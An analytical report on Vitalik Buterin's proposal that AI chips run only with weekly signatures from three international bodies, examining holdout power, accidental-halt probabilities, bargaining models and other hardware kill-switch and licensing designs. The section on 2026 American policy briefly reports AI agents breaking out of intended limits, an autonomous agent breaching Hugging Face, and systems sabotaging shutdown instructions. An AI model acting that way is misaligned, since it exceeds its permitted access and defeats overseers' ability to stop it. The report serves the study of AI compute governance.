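# Holdout power when any one key holder can halt global AI compute

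## The proposal to make AI chips depend on signatures from three bodies

Holdout power is the leverage a party has when nothing can proceed without its consent. In the textbook example, a railway company needs forty adjoining plots and buys thirty-nine at the market price. The owner of the fortieth can then hold out for far more, because the other plots are of little use without it. Treaties and international organisations give each member the same power whenever their rules require everyone to agree.

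In the essay *d/acc*, published in January 2025, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin proposed a safety measure under which AI hardware would keep running only while three international bodies all signed a permission each week. The permission would cover every machine in the scheme or none of them, so if one body did not sign, most of the world's AI computing capacity would stop. Buterin meant this as an emergency brake, but it would also make each body's signature something that everyone else badly needs and cannot get elsewhere.

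### Compute, chips and signatures

In AI, compute means processing power. Developers need it to train a model and to run it for users, which they call inference. Both require enormous amounts of simple arithmetic, much of it done in parallel, on specialised processors (AI chips) that companies install by the thousand in data centers. A laptop can run a small model but cannot train a leading one. Chips attract regulators because an inspector can count them, whereas a model is a file that anyone who has it can copy.

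A digital signature proves that a particular party approved a particular message. The signer has two mathematically linked numbers, a secret key and a public key. They compute the signature from the message and the secret key, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message. The check fails if even one character of the message has changed. Nobody can feasibly work out the secret key from the public key, so a valid signature must come from someone who controls the secret key.

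In this report, a key holder is a body that controls one of the secret keys whose signatures AI chips need to keep running. An n-of-n rule requires all n holders to sign. Buterin's proposal uses a 3-of-3 rule. Under a 2-of-3 rule, any two signatures would be enough.

An n-of-n rule gives every key holder a veto, meaning the ability to block the result alone. Buterin had in mind a holder that refuses to sign because it believes an AI system is about to cause a catastrophe, but a holder could also use its veto to hold out, for example by refusing to sign until some government drops a tariff. The chips stop in either case, and the missing signature alone doesn't show why the holder refused.

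### Where the idea comes from

The essay's title abbreviates a philosophy that Buterin calls "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration." The philosophy favors speeding up technologies that help people defend themselves, but without giving more power to a central authority. Buterin thinks the central authority is often itself the source of risk.

AI safety researchers had objected to an earlier version of this philosophy. They argued that if strong AI is three years away and superintelligence another three, good defenses will take too long to build, and somebody also has to slow down the dangerous work. Buterin found this the most compelling criticism and tried to describe what regulation would be acceptable if the risk were high and there were perhaps five years left.

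Buterin begins with two doubts about regulation in general. The first is that rules tend to fit the technology of the day too closely. SB-1047, a 2024 California bill, applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and soon afterwards the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 reached a high standard for about $6 million. The second is that he expects any government that passes a safety law to exempt its own military, and he thinks militaries are the most likely to cause an AI catastrophe.

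Buterin's first choice is therefore liability, which would let people sue if an AI system caused them legally actionable damage. They might sue users, the companies that offer a model as a service, or its developers. Buterin also suggests holding liable the owners of any equipment that an AI hacks into on the way to doing catastrophic harm, which would give them a reason to secure it. Liability adapts to new technology better than a cost threshold does, but Buterin concedes that it does not reach militaries and other actors above the law.

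The signature scheme is the fallback. Buterin would turn to it only if persuaded that the world needed something more "muscular" than liability.

### What the scheme consists of

The aim is to be able to cut the world's available compute by about 90 to 99 percent for one to two years at a critical moment, which Buterin calls a soft pause. He argues that a year of work in "wartime mode" can be worth a hundred years of complacency. He mentions simpler ways to do this, such as requiring owners to register hardware and verifying its location, and then describes a more advanced one.

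Manufacturers would fit industrial-scale AI hardware, but not consumer hardware, with a trusted chip. The chip would let the machine keep running only if it received a signature every week from each of three major international bodies. At least one of these bodies would have to have no military affiliation.

Signing would also be all-or-nothing. The signatures would be device-independent, meaning that the signed permission would name no particular machine, so a permission that works for one would work for all. Buterin suggests that the hardware could optionally also require a zero-knowledge proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, and a blockchain is a public ledger that no single party can rewrite. With this addition, the three bodies could not pass a permission privately to a favored user,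 because everyone would have access to it on the ledger. Buterin concludes that there would be "no practical way" to authorize one device without authorizing the rest.

If the covered machines either all run or all stop, the figure of 90 to 99 percent must be the share of the world's compute inside the scheme, rather than an adjustable setting. The remaining 1 to 10 percent would be in laptops and other hardware outside it. A key holder that wanted to slow compute by 20 percent would have no way to do so.

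### Buterin's reasons

Several of the reasons for the proposal concern effectiveness. If warning signs appeared that a near-superintelligent system was beginning to risk catastrophic damage, governments would want to slow the transition, and at present they have no quick way to do so. Buterin also notes that AI quality has depended heavily on compute across several generations, so a rule about hardware should stay useful longer than one about training cost. He thinks a 90 to 99 percent cut in compute could decide whether people win or lose a fast contest with a runaway AI.

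The scheme would also limit intrusion. Because it leaves out consumer devices and accepts less than a complete stop, nobody would have to put kill switches in home laptops or force draconian measures on small countries. The weekly signature would also make the scheme harder to extend to consumer hardware, because the public would resist having to go online every week.

Legislators can write exceptions into a law that orders a shutdown, and Buterin expects them to drift towards exempting the armed forces. An all-or-nothing condition built into the hardware, which inspectors could verify at random, would make it difficult to exempt anyone.

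Buterin also prefers the scheme to export controls, the hardware policy that governments already pursue, which rest on trusting one's own side and distrusting the other. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has argued that the United States should race to a decisive advantage and then essentially force China to accept a limit on its hardware. Buterin thinks this is risky, and would rather "limit everyone on an equal footing" and do the hard work of cooperation. The scheme would treat the countries and companies that run chips equally, but only states with decisive influence over one of the three bodies could stop everyone's chips.

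Holdout power most directly threatens the last reason, Buterin's argument that the capability to pause would do developers little harm until the critical moment arrives. This is true if the three bodies routinely sign every week and refuse only in an emergency, but much less clearly true if a body can refuse, or hint that it might, whenever it wants something.

Buterin does not discuss a holder who withholds a signature for gain. The passage names none of the three bodies, gives no method for choosing them, and sets no test that a holder must meet before refusing to sign. Nor does Buterin explain why the chips should need all three signatures rather than two. The likely reason is caution, since a pause that any one of three parties can trigger is more likely to happen when it is needed. The proposal takes up only a few paragraphs of a long essay, though, and Buterin says that both liability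 and the hardware pause have holes and are "only temporary stopgaps", because a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what a supercomputer can do today.

Buterin returned to the idea in December 2025, after U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on new AI data centers. Basu reported in *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call* that Buterin replied on X that it would be better to build a "pause button" able to cut computing power by 90 to 99 percent if the risks became acute, and to distinguish very large data centers from small or decentralized systems. The January essay gave the same range, but Basu does not mention signatures or key holders. Francis (2026) reported in *Crypto Bubble Check* in November that Buterin backs slowing the AI data center race, so he may since have moved towards slowing down sooner.

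### Kill switches in American policy, December 2026

No government has adopted anything like the three-signature scheme, but the broader idea of an emergency stop moved quickly into American politics in 2026, after a summer of incidents in which AI agents broke out of their intended limits. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) cites a poll in which half of U.S. adults said AI development should pause. Klaassen and Frazier complain that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what would be shut off, and when that would be justified.

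The most detailed federal text is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop their systems. It would cover systems trained with more than $100 million of computing, at companies that sell access to them and took in at least $500 million from them in the previous year. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached the AI platform Hugging Face.

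Only the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a stop. The Secretary would have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred and consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but would not need their agreement. Covered incidents include cases where a system sabotages an instruction to shut it down, or where its unintended conduct kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. The order would go to the company concerned and would have to be proportionate, so it might only slow a system or cut off certain users.

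A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. By late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

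Both of Buterin's doubts about ordinary regulation apply to this bill. It relies on a training-cost threshold of $100 million, the same figure as SB-1047. It also covers only companies that sell access to a system and earn large revenues from it, so it would not cover a model that a military built and ran for itself. The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face breach that preceded it. Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach began inside a test of an unreleased model, while the bill excludes incidents in structured testing and covers systems offered to third parties.

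California is at an earlier stage. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order that asked experts to consider a shutoff but did not itself require one, according to CBS News in *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). The experts' recommendations came out on November 18. The governor's office, in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), described a power for the state to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It would apply when companies refuse to contain a system, according to a CalMatters story in the Lost Coast Outpost, *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). These are proposals for legislation, and legislators cannot introduce bills until they return on December 7. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on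 "real shutdown authority".

Neither the Lieu and Moran bill nor the California plan divides the decision among several key holders, and both aim at a narrower target than Buterin does. *AI Kill Switches*, by Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues (2026) at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, notes that a hardware intervention can disconnect a single chip or an entire data center, and that broader interventions may cause more disruption. It advises officials to look for the least disruptive measure that will halt the incident. Buterin's scheme deliberately rules out selective shutdowns, because a switch that can exempt some users can also exempt armies.

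The larger difference is what happens when nobody acts. If the Secretary of Homeland Security does nothing, every AI system in the country keeps running. To stop one, the Secretary has to make a finding, issue an order and defend it in court, and the company still has to comply. Under Buterin's rule, the chips stop on their own unless all three bodies sign. A key holder would not need to allege an incident or persuade a judge. It would only need to withhold its signature for a week, and every government and company that depends on the chips would have a reason to ask what it wanted in return for signing.

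## How one missing signature stops every chip

Buterin specifies three signatures, a weekly interval and an all-or-nothing condition, but not the exact steps. The simplest version that fits would work like this:

1. The key holders agree on a short message, such as "Covered AI chips may run until midnight UTC on Monday 14 December." The message contains a date but no serial number, owner or country.
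2. Each of the three holders signs that exact text with its own secret key.
3. The holders publish the message and the signatures, which together take up a few hundred bytes.
4. Data center operators download the file and pass a copy to every covered chip.
5. A security circuit in each chip checks the signatures against three public keys that the manufacturer stored there. If all three match and the date is later than the chip's current deadline, the circuit moves the deadline forward.
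6. The chip counts down to its deadline. If a new permission arrives in time, it keeps running without a break. Otherwise it stops.

If one holder does not sign the next message, each chip receives two valid signatures out of three, which has the same effect as receiving none. The old permission lasts until midnight on Monday, when every covered chip in the world stops. The chips start again once the third signature arrives and operators pass on the completed file.

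Each chip stops when its permission to run expires, so nobody has to send a command to stop. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is the only reliable way to build a remote off-switch. A chip's owner controls what information reaches it and could block a stop signal, but blocking a permission would only shut down the owner's own chip. Engineers call this a dead man's switch, after the handle in a train cab that brakes the train when the driver lets go.

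A holder that wants to stop the chips has to wait for the current permission to run out, so the validity period determines how quickly it can stop them. If an emergency comes at a random moment in the week, the wait averages three and a half days and can be almost seven. It would be longer if the holders had signed several weeks ahead for convenience.

Keeping the chips off also takes persistence. Buterin's soft pause would last one to two years, so at least one signature would have to be missing every week for 52 to 104 weeks in a row. One holder could do this alone, or several could take turns. The pause would end in the first week that all three signed.

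### Why nobody can authorize a single chip

Every covered chip runs the same check on the same text with the same three public keys, so if the check succeeds in one chip, it succeeds in all of them. To authorize a single machine, the holders would have to sign a message that only that machine accepts, such as one with its serial number, but the chips would have no rule for reading such a message. For the same reason, the holders cannot leave anyone out.

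Most published licensing schemes can stop some chips without stopping all of them. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) designed a license that names the chip it is for. If inspectors find that some chips are missing, the regulator can stop renewing the licenses for those chips and keep renewing the rest.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a later, even more specific design, in which each chip contains thousands of small security circuits. Each circuit generates a random number, and a license works only for the circuit whose number it contains. In Petrie's example, a million chips have a thousand circuits each, and every circuit needs two licenses a day. The total is two billion licenses a day, compared with one message a week in Buterin's scheme.

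The random number also shows that a license is fresh. A message shared by all chips cannot contain a different random number for each, so Buterin's chips would have to check the date instead, which requires a trustworthy clock. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) also relies on an onboard clock in its scheme for updating the rules that chips enforce.

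The three holders could still favor one user by signing a message, keeping it private and giving the file to one company or army, while everyone else's chips stopped at the end of the week. Buterin's optional blockchain proof prevents this, because a chip that requires the proof will not run on a message that was kept private.

Aarne and Petrie see a similar danger in their own scheme. Several governments might jointly approve a stricter rule, and one of them might then secretly sign an extension of the old rule for some of its own data centers. Devices running on the extension could not detect that a newer rule existed. Among other remedies, they suggest keeping each signing key inside a secure processor that numbers everything it signs.

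*Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015) presents a protocol for bodies such as software update services, whose secret keys attract hackers and spies. A user's computer accepts a statement from such a body only after a diverse group of witnesses has checked it and logged it publicly. In the prototype, more than 8,000 witnesses could sign a statement in under two seconds, so speed should not be an obstacle for a weekly message.

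Proof of publication does nothing about a holder that refuses to sign. It also adds another part that has to work every week. If the ledger or the proof system failed for long enough, the chips would stop even if all three holders had signed.

### How many refusals it takes

Suppose there are n holders and the chips need k signatures. If r holders refuse, n − r signatures remain. The chips run as long as n − r is at least k, and they stop once r is greater than n − k. The smallest number of refusals that stops the chips is therefore n − k + 1. Under a 3-of-3 rule this is one, and under a 2-of-3 rule it is two. (Aarne and Petrie give n − k as the number of votes a state needs to block a new rule alone, which is one too few. If one holder refuses under a 2-of-3 rule, the other two can still sign.)

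If the chips need signatures from k of the n key holders to run, any n − k + 1 holders can stop them by refusing to sign. These two numbers always add up to n + 1, so lowering the number needed to stop the chips by one raises the number needed to run them by one.

Under Buterin's rule, a government that wants the chips to keep running has to win over all three holders, because no other body can sign in place of one that refuses. It needs all three signatures every week, or 156 a year, while a party that wants to stop the chips only has to persuade one holder to withhold one signature. Under a 2-of-3 rule, the government could settle for whichever two holders were easiest to convince.

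If chips stop unless every government in a set approves, each of those governments has its own kill switch. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that requiring approval from all or a majority of a set of governments could reduce any single party's control over a kill switch. This is right for majority approval, but not for unanimous approval when chips stop without it.

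Ansari also mentions proposals in which several jurisdictions would have to agree before anyone could disable chips. In a scheme based on expiring permissions, that would be a 1-of-n rule: any one holder can keep the chips running, so stopping them requires every holder to refuse. Petrie and colleagues list versions that require signatures from any one government, a majority or all of them. "Multilateral control" can describe all of these, although they distribute the power to stop the chips very differently.

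### Refusals and accidents

A chip can check signatures and a date, but not why a signature is missing. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for licensing AI agents, similarly has hardware enforce a signed license with a budget and an expiry date, while people outside the chip decide whether an agent has caused harm.

A holder may therefore stop the chips without deciding to. A fire might destroy the device that stores its key, or a cyberattack might take its offices offline for ten days. A court in its host country might order it not to sign during a lawsuit. Its member states might fail to pass a budget, so the staff who run the signing procedure stop work. In all these cases, the chips would stop at the deadline, just as they would after a deliberate refusal. If the holders publish their signatures separately, everyone can see whose is missing, but a holder could disguise a deliberate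 refusal as a technical fault.

A short outage need not stop the chips. Petrie's 2025 paper recommends licenses that last for days, so that people have time to restore communications. It also recommends backup routes such as satellite links or physical delivery. A weekly permission leaves similar time for repairs if the holders sign early in the week. If they wait until the last hour, a one-hour outage is enough to stop the chips. Court cases and budget disputes can easily last longer than a week.

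Losing a key is worse because the effect may be permanent. In Petrie's design, the manufacturer builds the public keys into the circuit, where nobody can change them later. Petrie warns that the chips would never run again if someone destroyed every key that can generate licenses, and recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. Under a 3-of-3 rule with fixed public keys, losing any one key would stop the chips permanently. Under a 2-of-3 rule, the two remaining holders could keep the chips running, but each would then have a veto.

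#### How often accidents would stop the chips

Suppose each of the three holders independently fails to sign in 0.1 percent of weeks, or about one week in 19 years. The chance that all three sign in a given week is 0.999³, or about 99.7 percent. The chance that they do so for 52 weeks in a row is 0.999¹⁵⁶, or about 85.5 percent. Even with holders this reliable, the chips would have about a 14.5 percent chance of stopping at least once in a year, and about a 79 percent chance over ten years.

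Under a 2-of-3 rule, at least two holders have to fail in the same week. The chance of this is 3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³, or about three in a million, which comes to about 0.016 percent over a year. The same method gives results for other rules:

| Rule | Missing signatures that stop the chips | Chance of at least one accidental stop in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3-of-3 | 1 | 14.5% |
| 2-of-3 | 2 | 0.016% |
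| 1-of-3 | 3 | 0.000005% |
| 5-of-5 | 1 | 22.9% |
| 4-of-5 | 2 | 0.052% |

Adding holders makes an n-of-n rule more fragile, since more bodies can fail. The blockchain proof has the same effect as another holder. If publication, like each holder, failed in 0.1 percent of weeks, the chance of at least one halt in a year under Buterin's rule would rise from 14.5 to 18.8 percent.

The 0.1 percent is an assumption, because nobody has run a system like this, but the 3-of-3 rule leaves little room for error under any plausible figure. To keep the risk of an accidental stop below 1 percent a year, each holder could miss no more than about one week in 15,500, or one week every 300 years.

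The holders might not fail independently, especially if they use the same signing software or cloud provider, or have offices in the same country. Suppose a tenth of each holder's failures come from a common cause that affects all three. The yearly risk under the 2-of-3 rule then rises more than thirtyfold, from 0.016 percent to about 0.53 percent, because the spare holder fails in the same week as the others.

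Under the 3-of-3 rule, the risk falls slightly, to about 13.6 percent, because failures that would have stopped the chips in three different weeks now coincide. If the holders only ever failed together, both rules would give a risk of about 5.1 percent. The 2-of-3 rule is much safer against accidents only if the holders have little in common, so they would need separate software, staff and host countries.

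### What published designs specify

Other authors have worked out parts of a similar system in more detail. Petrie's 2024 design would add licensing to existing chips by updating their firmware, the basic software that controls the hardware. Each license allows a certain number of clock cycles, the ticks that time a chip's operations. The paper's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in just under a week.

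Petrie's 2025 design builds the off-switch into the chip's circuitry. Each security circuit controls a small but essential function, such as part of the logic for addition. The circuit has an allowance that is zero when the chip powers on, rises when a valid license arrives and falls with each operation. Each circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would use about half a percent of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

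Petrie and colleagues propose a more general system called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, in work commissioned by the British research agency ARIA. A tamper-proof enclosure would hold the AI chip and a second processor, which would check what the chip was doing and could enforce rules. Aarne and Petrie consider how states could use this in a treaty. In their basic version, a small group of major states or blocs, called approvers, must all sign each update to the rules, and every update eventually expires.

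*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a Compute Pause Button that uses licenses as one of several tools. License approval could be automatic in normal times, and the authority would refuse renewals when the risk was high. The paper cites Intel's On Demand program, which switches on processor features after sale, as a commercial precedent.

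| Design | Who signs | How long a permission lasts | What happens at expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buterin, *d/acc* | Three international bodies, all of them | One week | Chips stop |
| Petrie, firmware license | One regulator, several, or a share such as two-thirds | A set number of clock cycles | Chip halts until it has a new license |
| Petrie, embedded off-switch | Left open; could be national regulators or treaty members | Long enough to repair a broken connection, e.g. days | Essential circuits stop working |
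| Aarne and Petrie, rule updates | All approvers | For example, three months | Chip locks down or falls back to basic rules |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues, licenses | A national regulator or treaty body | A fixed amount of computation or time | Shutdown or severe slowdown |

When a license expires, the chip could slow down instead of stopping completely. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also allows for reduced capacity, and Ansari describes a RAND design in which chips fall to 1 percent of their normal performance. Petrie and colleagues suggest a "baseline ruleset" that would always permit some computing, such as work on small clusters or running particular models that authorities had approved as safe. This would limit the power of whoever signs the licenses, but Petrie and colleagues expect it to be hard to build because nobody could reliably correct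 a mistake in the baseline afterwards.

Of these designs, the one by Aarne and Petrie most directly addresses a signer who holds out. They warn that if all devices locked down whenever negotiations failed, approvers could "extract excessive concessions from others." An approver that had found a way around the controls on its own chips would have an even stronger reason to refuse.

They propose letting a smaller number of approvers, such as a majority, extend the current rules while talks continue. New rules would still need everyone's signature. They also consider keeping the veto, on the grounds that a technology with global and possibly existential consequences should perhaps go ahead only if all the major parties consent.

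### How much of the hardware exists

Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI on a four-point scale. Off-switches built into chips get the second-lowest rating, for ideas that are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Control by several parties who must all sign gets the lowest, "speculative." Ansari's assessment concerns signatures for starting large training runs, which is a narrower task than keeping every chip running. Even for that task, Ansari lists basic questions that nobody has settled, including how to manage the keys, how to choose the signatories and what to do when one of them does not respond, which under Buterin's rule would stop the chips.

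Other assessments agree. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) give hardware-enabled controls their lowest readiness grade. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) notes that enforcement mechanisms are still mostly policy proposals rather than buildable chip designs. It proposes slowing chips selectively, because a complete shutdown would disrupt harmless work on the same system.

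Some of the components already exist. According to Nvidia's documentation, the H100 checks that its firmware is genuine and protects against reinstalling older versions. Petrie inferred from this in 2024 that the chip probably had the features a firmware license needs. Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take about three months and a more robust version six, though it would offer less protection against physical tampering than purpose-built hardware.

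Purpose-built hardware would take much longer. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) advises organizations to request new security features while chipmakers are still planning a chip, because these features take years to develop. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, then another four years to deploy them widely enough. A program that started in December 2026 would therefore finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, later than the five years Buterin allowed for in January 2025. On that timeline, only the firmware version could arrive early enough.

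### Which chips would keep running

Buterin would exempt consumer hardware. The exemption would leave out a fair amount of computing power, since Aarne and Petrie note that Nvidia's best gaming chips are not dramatically weaker for AI than its data center chips. They still think an exemption is workable, because consumer chips are probably too few and too scattered to replace data centers, and anyone who tried to buy them in bulk would attract attention. Barnett and colleagues also hope to exempt consumer computers, but not if advanced models have already spread widely or if dangerous AI comes to need very little computing power.

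The scheme would also not cover chips made before it began, because Buterin describes a component that manufacturers would add to new hardware. Aarne and Petrie suggest using manufacturers' records to take a census of existing AI chips, and hope that owners could return some for refitting. A state with its own chip factories could keep making chips without the component. Petrie and colleagues concede that such a state could gradually leave even a hardware-enforced agreement.

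How soon the older chips would stop mattering depends on how fast total computing power grows. Petrie's 2025 paper cites an estimate by Luke Emberson and David Owen that the computing power of all Nvidia chips in use doubles every ten months. Suppose this continued, every new data center chip had the component and no old chips went out of use. Covered chips would then make up half of the total after ten months, 90 percent after about 33 months and 99 percent after about five and a half years. A missing signature in the tenth month would stop half of the world's data center computing, but a missing signature could not produce even the smallest cut that Buterin has in mind until almost two years later.

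## What a signature is worth in a negotiation

A key holder can ask for something in return for signing only because everyone else dislikes what happens if the parties fail to agree, which economists call the default outcome. Under Buterin's rule, the default outcome is that the chips stop, and most of a holder's bargaining power comes from that.

### Why the default outcome matters so much

Each weekly signature works like a renewal vote, so a key holder who refuses to sign halts compute that others already use. Many other vetoes only block something new. If one member of a trade bloc vetoes a new agreement, for example, the others lose the benefits they hoped for but keep the trade they already have.

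Suppose the world's AI chips are worth 10 a week to the people who use them, and a planned expansion would raise this to 11. If users need a holder's consent only for the expansion, they lose 1 a week when the holder refuses. If they need it to keep any chips running, they lose all 11. The same veto therefore lets the holder withhold eleven times as much in the second case.

In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) model how the default affects local referendums. An "agenda setter", such as a school superintendent, proposes a budget that voters can only accept or reject. If they reject it, spending goes to a default level already set by law. The setter wants the largest budget that will pass. Each voter has an ideal level of spending and likes a budget less the further it is above or below that level.

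If the deciding voter's ideal school budget is $100 million and they dislike overspending and underspending equally, they will accept anything up to $120 million when the fall-back is $80 million. They will accept up to $150 million when the fall-back is $50 million, and up to $200 million, twice what they want, when it is zero and the schools would close. The setter has nothing to gain only if the fall-back is at least $100 million.

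Romer and Rosenthal prove more generally that, as long as the fall-back is below the median voter's ideal, lowering it never reduces the budget the setter can pass and may increase that budget. In another example, a highway department proposes to replace an old bridge. Under standard cost-benefit analysis, the best size for the new bridge doesn't depend on the state of the old one. But the worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a replacement the department can get approved. If the old bridge is bad enough, every voter would prefer a smaller plan than the one that wins.

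A key holder is in the setter's position if it can make governments choose between meeting its demand and having the chips stop. The scheme's designer chooses the fall-back, which the key holder, like the setter, must take as given. Buterin's design sets it at zero compute for every covered chip.

Congress was then considering a law that would have made federal programs justify their budgets from zero every five years, which its supporters hoped would eliminate waste. Romer and Rosenthal suspected that the law might strengthen agencies whose programs a majority would never allow to end, because those agencies could use the prospect of a zero budget as a threat. Buterin's rule would require 260 renewals in five years instead of one, and few governments would be willing to let AI computing stop.

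A rule change in Oregon later provided a test. The state's school districts had fall-back budgets based partly on their 1916 tax base, so the amounts varied widely for reasons unrelated to current needs, and many were zero. From 1987 through 1990, a district whose budget was rejected kept at least its previous year's spending. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2017) found in *The twilight of the setter?* that this "safety net" sharply limited the use of the fall-back as a threat to get large budgets approved.

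This is good evidence that the default can matter a lot even when voters keep the same right to refuse. But it comes from school budgets in one state, where only one side could make proposals. Romer and Rosenthal's model also covers only a single vote, in which everyone knows what the voters want and nobody trades support on one issue for support on another. Key holders would decide every week, and a holdout would be looking for that kind of trade. The model explains why a key holder can demand more for consenting when the default is worse, but to estimate how much they can demand, we need a model in which both sides can bargain.

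### A worked example with one holder

The mathematician John Nash provided one. In Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, two parties can both gain by agreeing, and each measures its gain from the default outcome. Nash looked for a settlement that meets three conditions:

- No other possible settlement is better for both parties.
- If the parties are in identical positions, they gain equally.
- Ruling out settlements that they would not have chosen anyway does not change the result.

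Nash proved that only one settlement meets all three conditions, whatever units the parties use to measure their gains. That settlement maximizes the product of the two parties' gains.

To apply this to the chips, suppose for now that there is only one key holder. A week of compute is worth V to users, a single party that stands for all the companies and governments that depend on the chips. It is worth c to the holder, whose staff or member states also use AI. Without a signature, both lose this value. The users can offer a side payment, which is a concession on another matter, in money or policy, given in return for consent. If they pay t, they gain V − t and the holder gains c + t. The product (V − t)(c + t) is largest when the two gains are equal, so:

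t = (V − c) / 2

With the made-up values V = 10 and c = 2, the payment is 4 and each side gains 6.

The result would be different if one side could make a single final offer, like the setter in the referendum model. The holder could then demand almost 10, the users' entire gain. If the users made the final offer, they could demand almost 2 from the holder, which would also rather pay than see the chips stop. Nash's answer, in which the holder receives 4, is halfway between the holder receiving 10 and paying 2.

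The payment is larger when the holder has less to lose from a halt. A holder that needs the chips as much as the users do (c = 10) gets nothing, one that doesn't care about AI (c = 0) gets 5, and one that would prefer the chips to be off (c = −2) gets 6. So every holder has a reason to play down how much it needs the chips. Buterin's rule requires a body without military ties, which might be more willing to stop a dangerous military project. But such a body might also lose less from a halt, and could then charge more for its signature.

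#### What users can keep

Some chips would still run without signatures, including consumer hardware and older data center chips. If these preserve a share s of the value, a refusal costs users only (1 − s)V, and the payment becomes:

t = ((1 − s)V − c) / 2

At s = 0.3, it falls from 4 to 2.5. At s = 0.8, it falls to zero, because users and the holder would then lose the same amount from a halt.

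The share s measures value rather than computing power. Users would presumably move their most valuable work to the chips that still ran, so a tenth of the compute might preserve well over a tenth of the value. Still, s would shrink as covered chips replaced older ones. If value were proportional to computing power, s would fall from 0.5 after ten months to 0.1 after 33 months under the earlier growth assumptions. The payment would rise from 1.5 to 3.5, even though V and the rule stayed the same.

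This formula applies to value that users keep receiving during the dispute. It does not work for every outside option, meaning anything a party can still do or have without an agreement. *An Outside Option Experiment* (1989) reports that economists had often treated outside options as the default in Nash's formula. A step-by-step analysis of bargaining predicts instead that an outside option makes no difference unless the party would leave to take it. In the experiment, this prediction did well compared with the conventional one.

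Suppose users could permanently abandon the scheme and build chips without the signing component, and that this would be worth 3 a week to them after costs. The original deal leaves them with 6, so their threat to leave isn't credible and the payment stays at 4. If leaving were worth 7, they would go unless the holder accepted 3 or less, and the payment would fall to 3. Having an alternative to signed chips therefore lowers the price of a signature only if the alternative is worth more to users than the 6 they already get.

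#### Where the example is unrealistic

Nash derives the even split by assuming that both parties are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) gives a more practical argument for it. In this paper, the parties take turns making offers, and they want to settle either because they are impatient or because the talks might break down. As the pressure to settle becomes very small, the outcome approaches Nash's solution.

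In such models, however, the more patient party gets a larger share. If the users were twice as impatient as the holder, the holder would get two-thirds of the joint gain of 12, and the payment would rise from 4 to 6. In a dispute over chips, the users would probably be the less patient side, since they would lose income every day.

Using money also makes the example simpler than a real negotiation. An international body might be unable to accept money and instead ask for a lower tariff, a seat on a committee or support in an unrelated vote. In Nash's barter example, Bill and Jack exchange some of their nine possessions. The solution gives Bill a gain of 12 and Jack a gain of 5, but each gain is measured on its own scale, and there is no common unit for comparing them. Governments trading policy concessions would have the same difficulty.

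Nash's two parties also always reach a deal, so the holder never has to carry out a refusal, and the example does not show whether it would.

### Three holders, and holders that others can replace

We can extend Nash's method to three holders under a 3-of-3 rule by maximizing the product of all four parties' gains. Users gain V − 3t and each holder gains c + t. The product is largest when these gains are equal, so t = (V − c)/4, which is 2 in the example. Each holder is paid half of what a single holder would be, but the users pay 6 in total instead of 4.

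With n holders, each gets (V − c)/(n + 1). There may be more effective vetoes than keys. If each of the three bodies needed unanimous approval from five member states, there would be 15 vetoes. If each state valued the chips at 2, it would get 0.5 under the formula, and the users would pay 7.5 of their 10.

This assumes that all the holders bargain separately. If the original three formed a bloc, they would have 6 of their own to lose, and Nash's two-party formula would give them only 2 in total, so holders in this model have a reason not to negotiate together.

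#### Counting who is decisive

The formulas above work only if everyone's consent is essential. To compare a 3-of-3 rule with a 2-of-3 rule, we need a measure that also works when two holders can act without the third. Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed one in a 1954 paper and applied it to the UN Security Council.

When parties agree to a proposal one at a time, the party whose agreement makes it pass is pivotal. A party's Shapley–Shubik index is the share of all possible orders of agreement in which it is pivotal.

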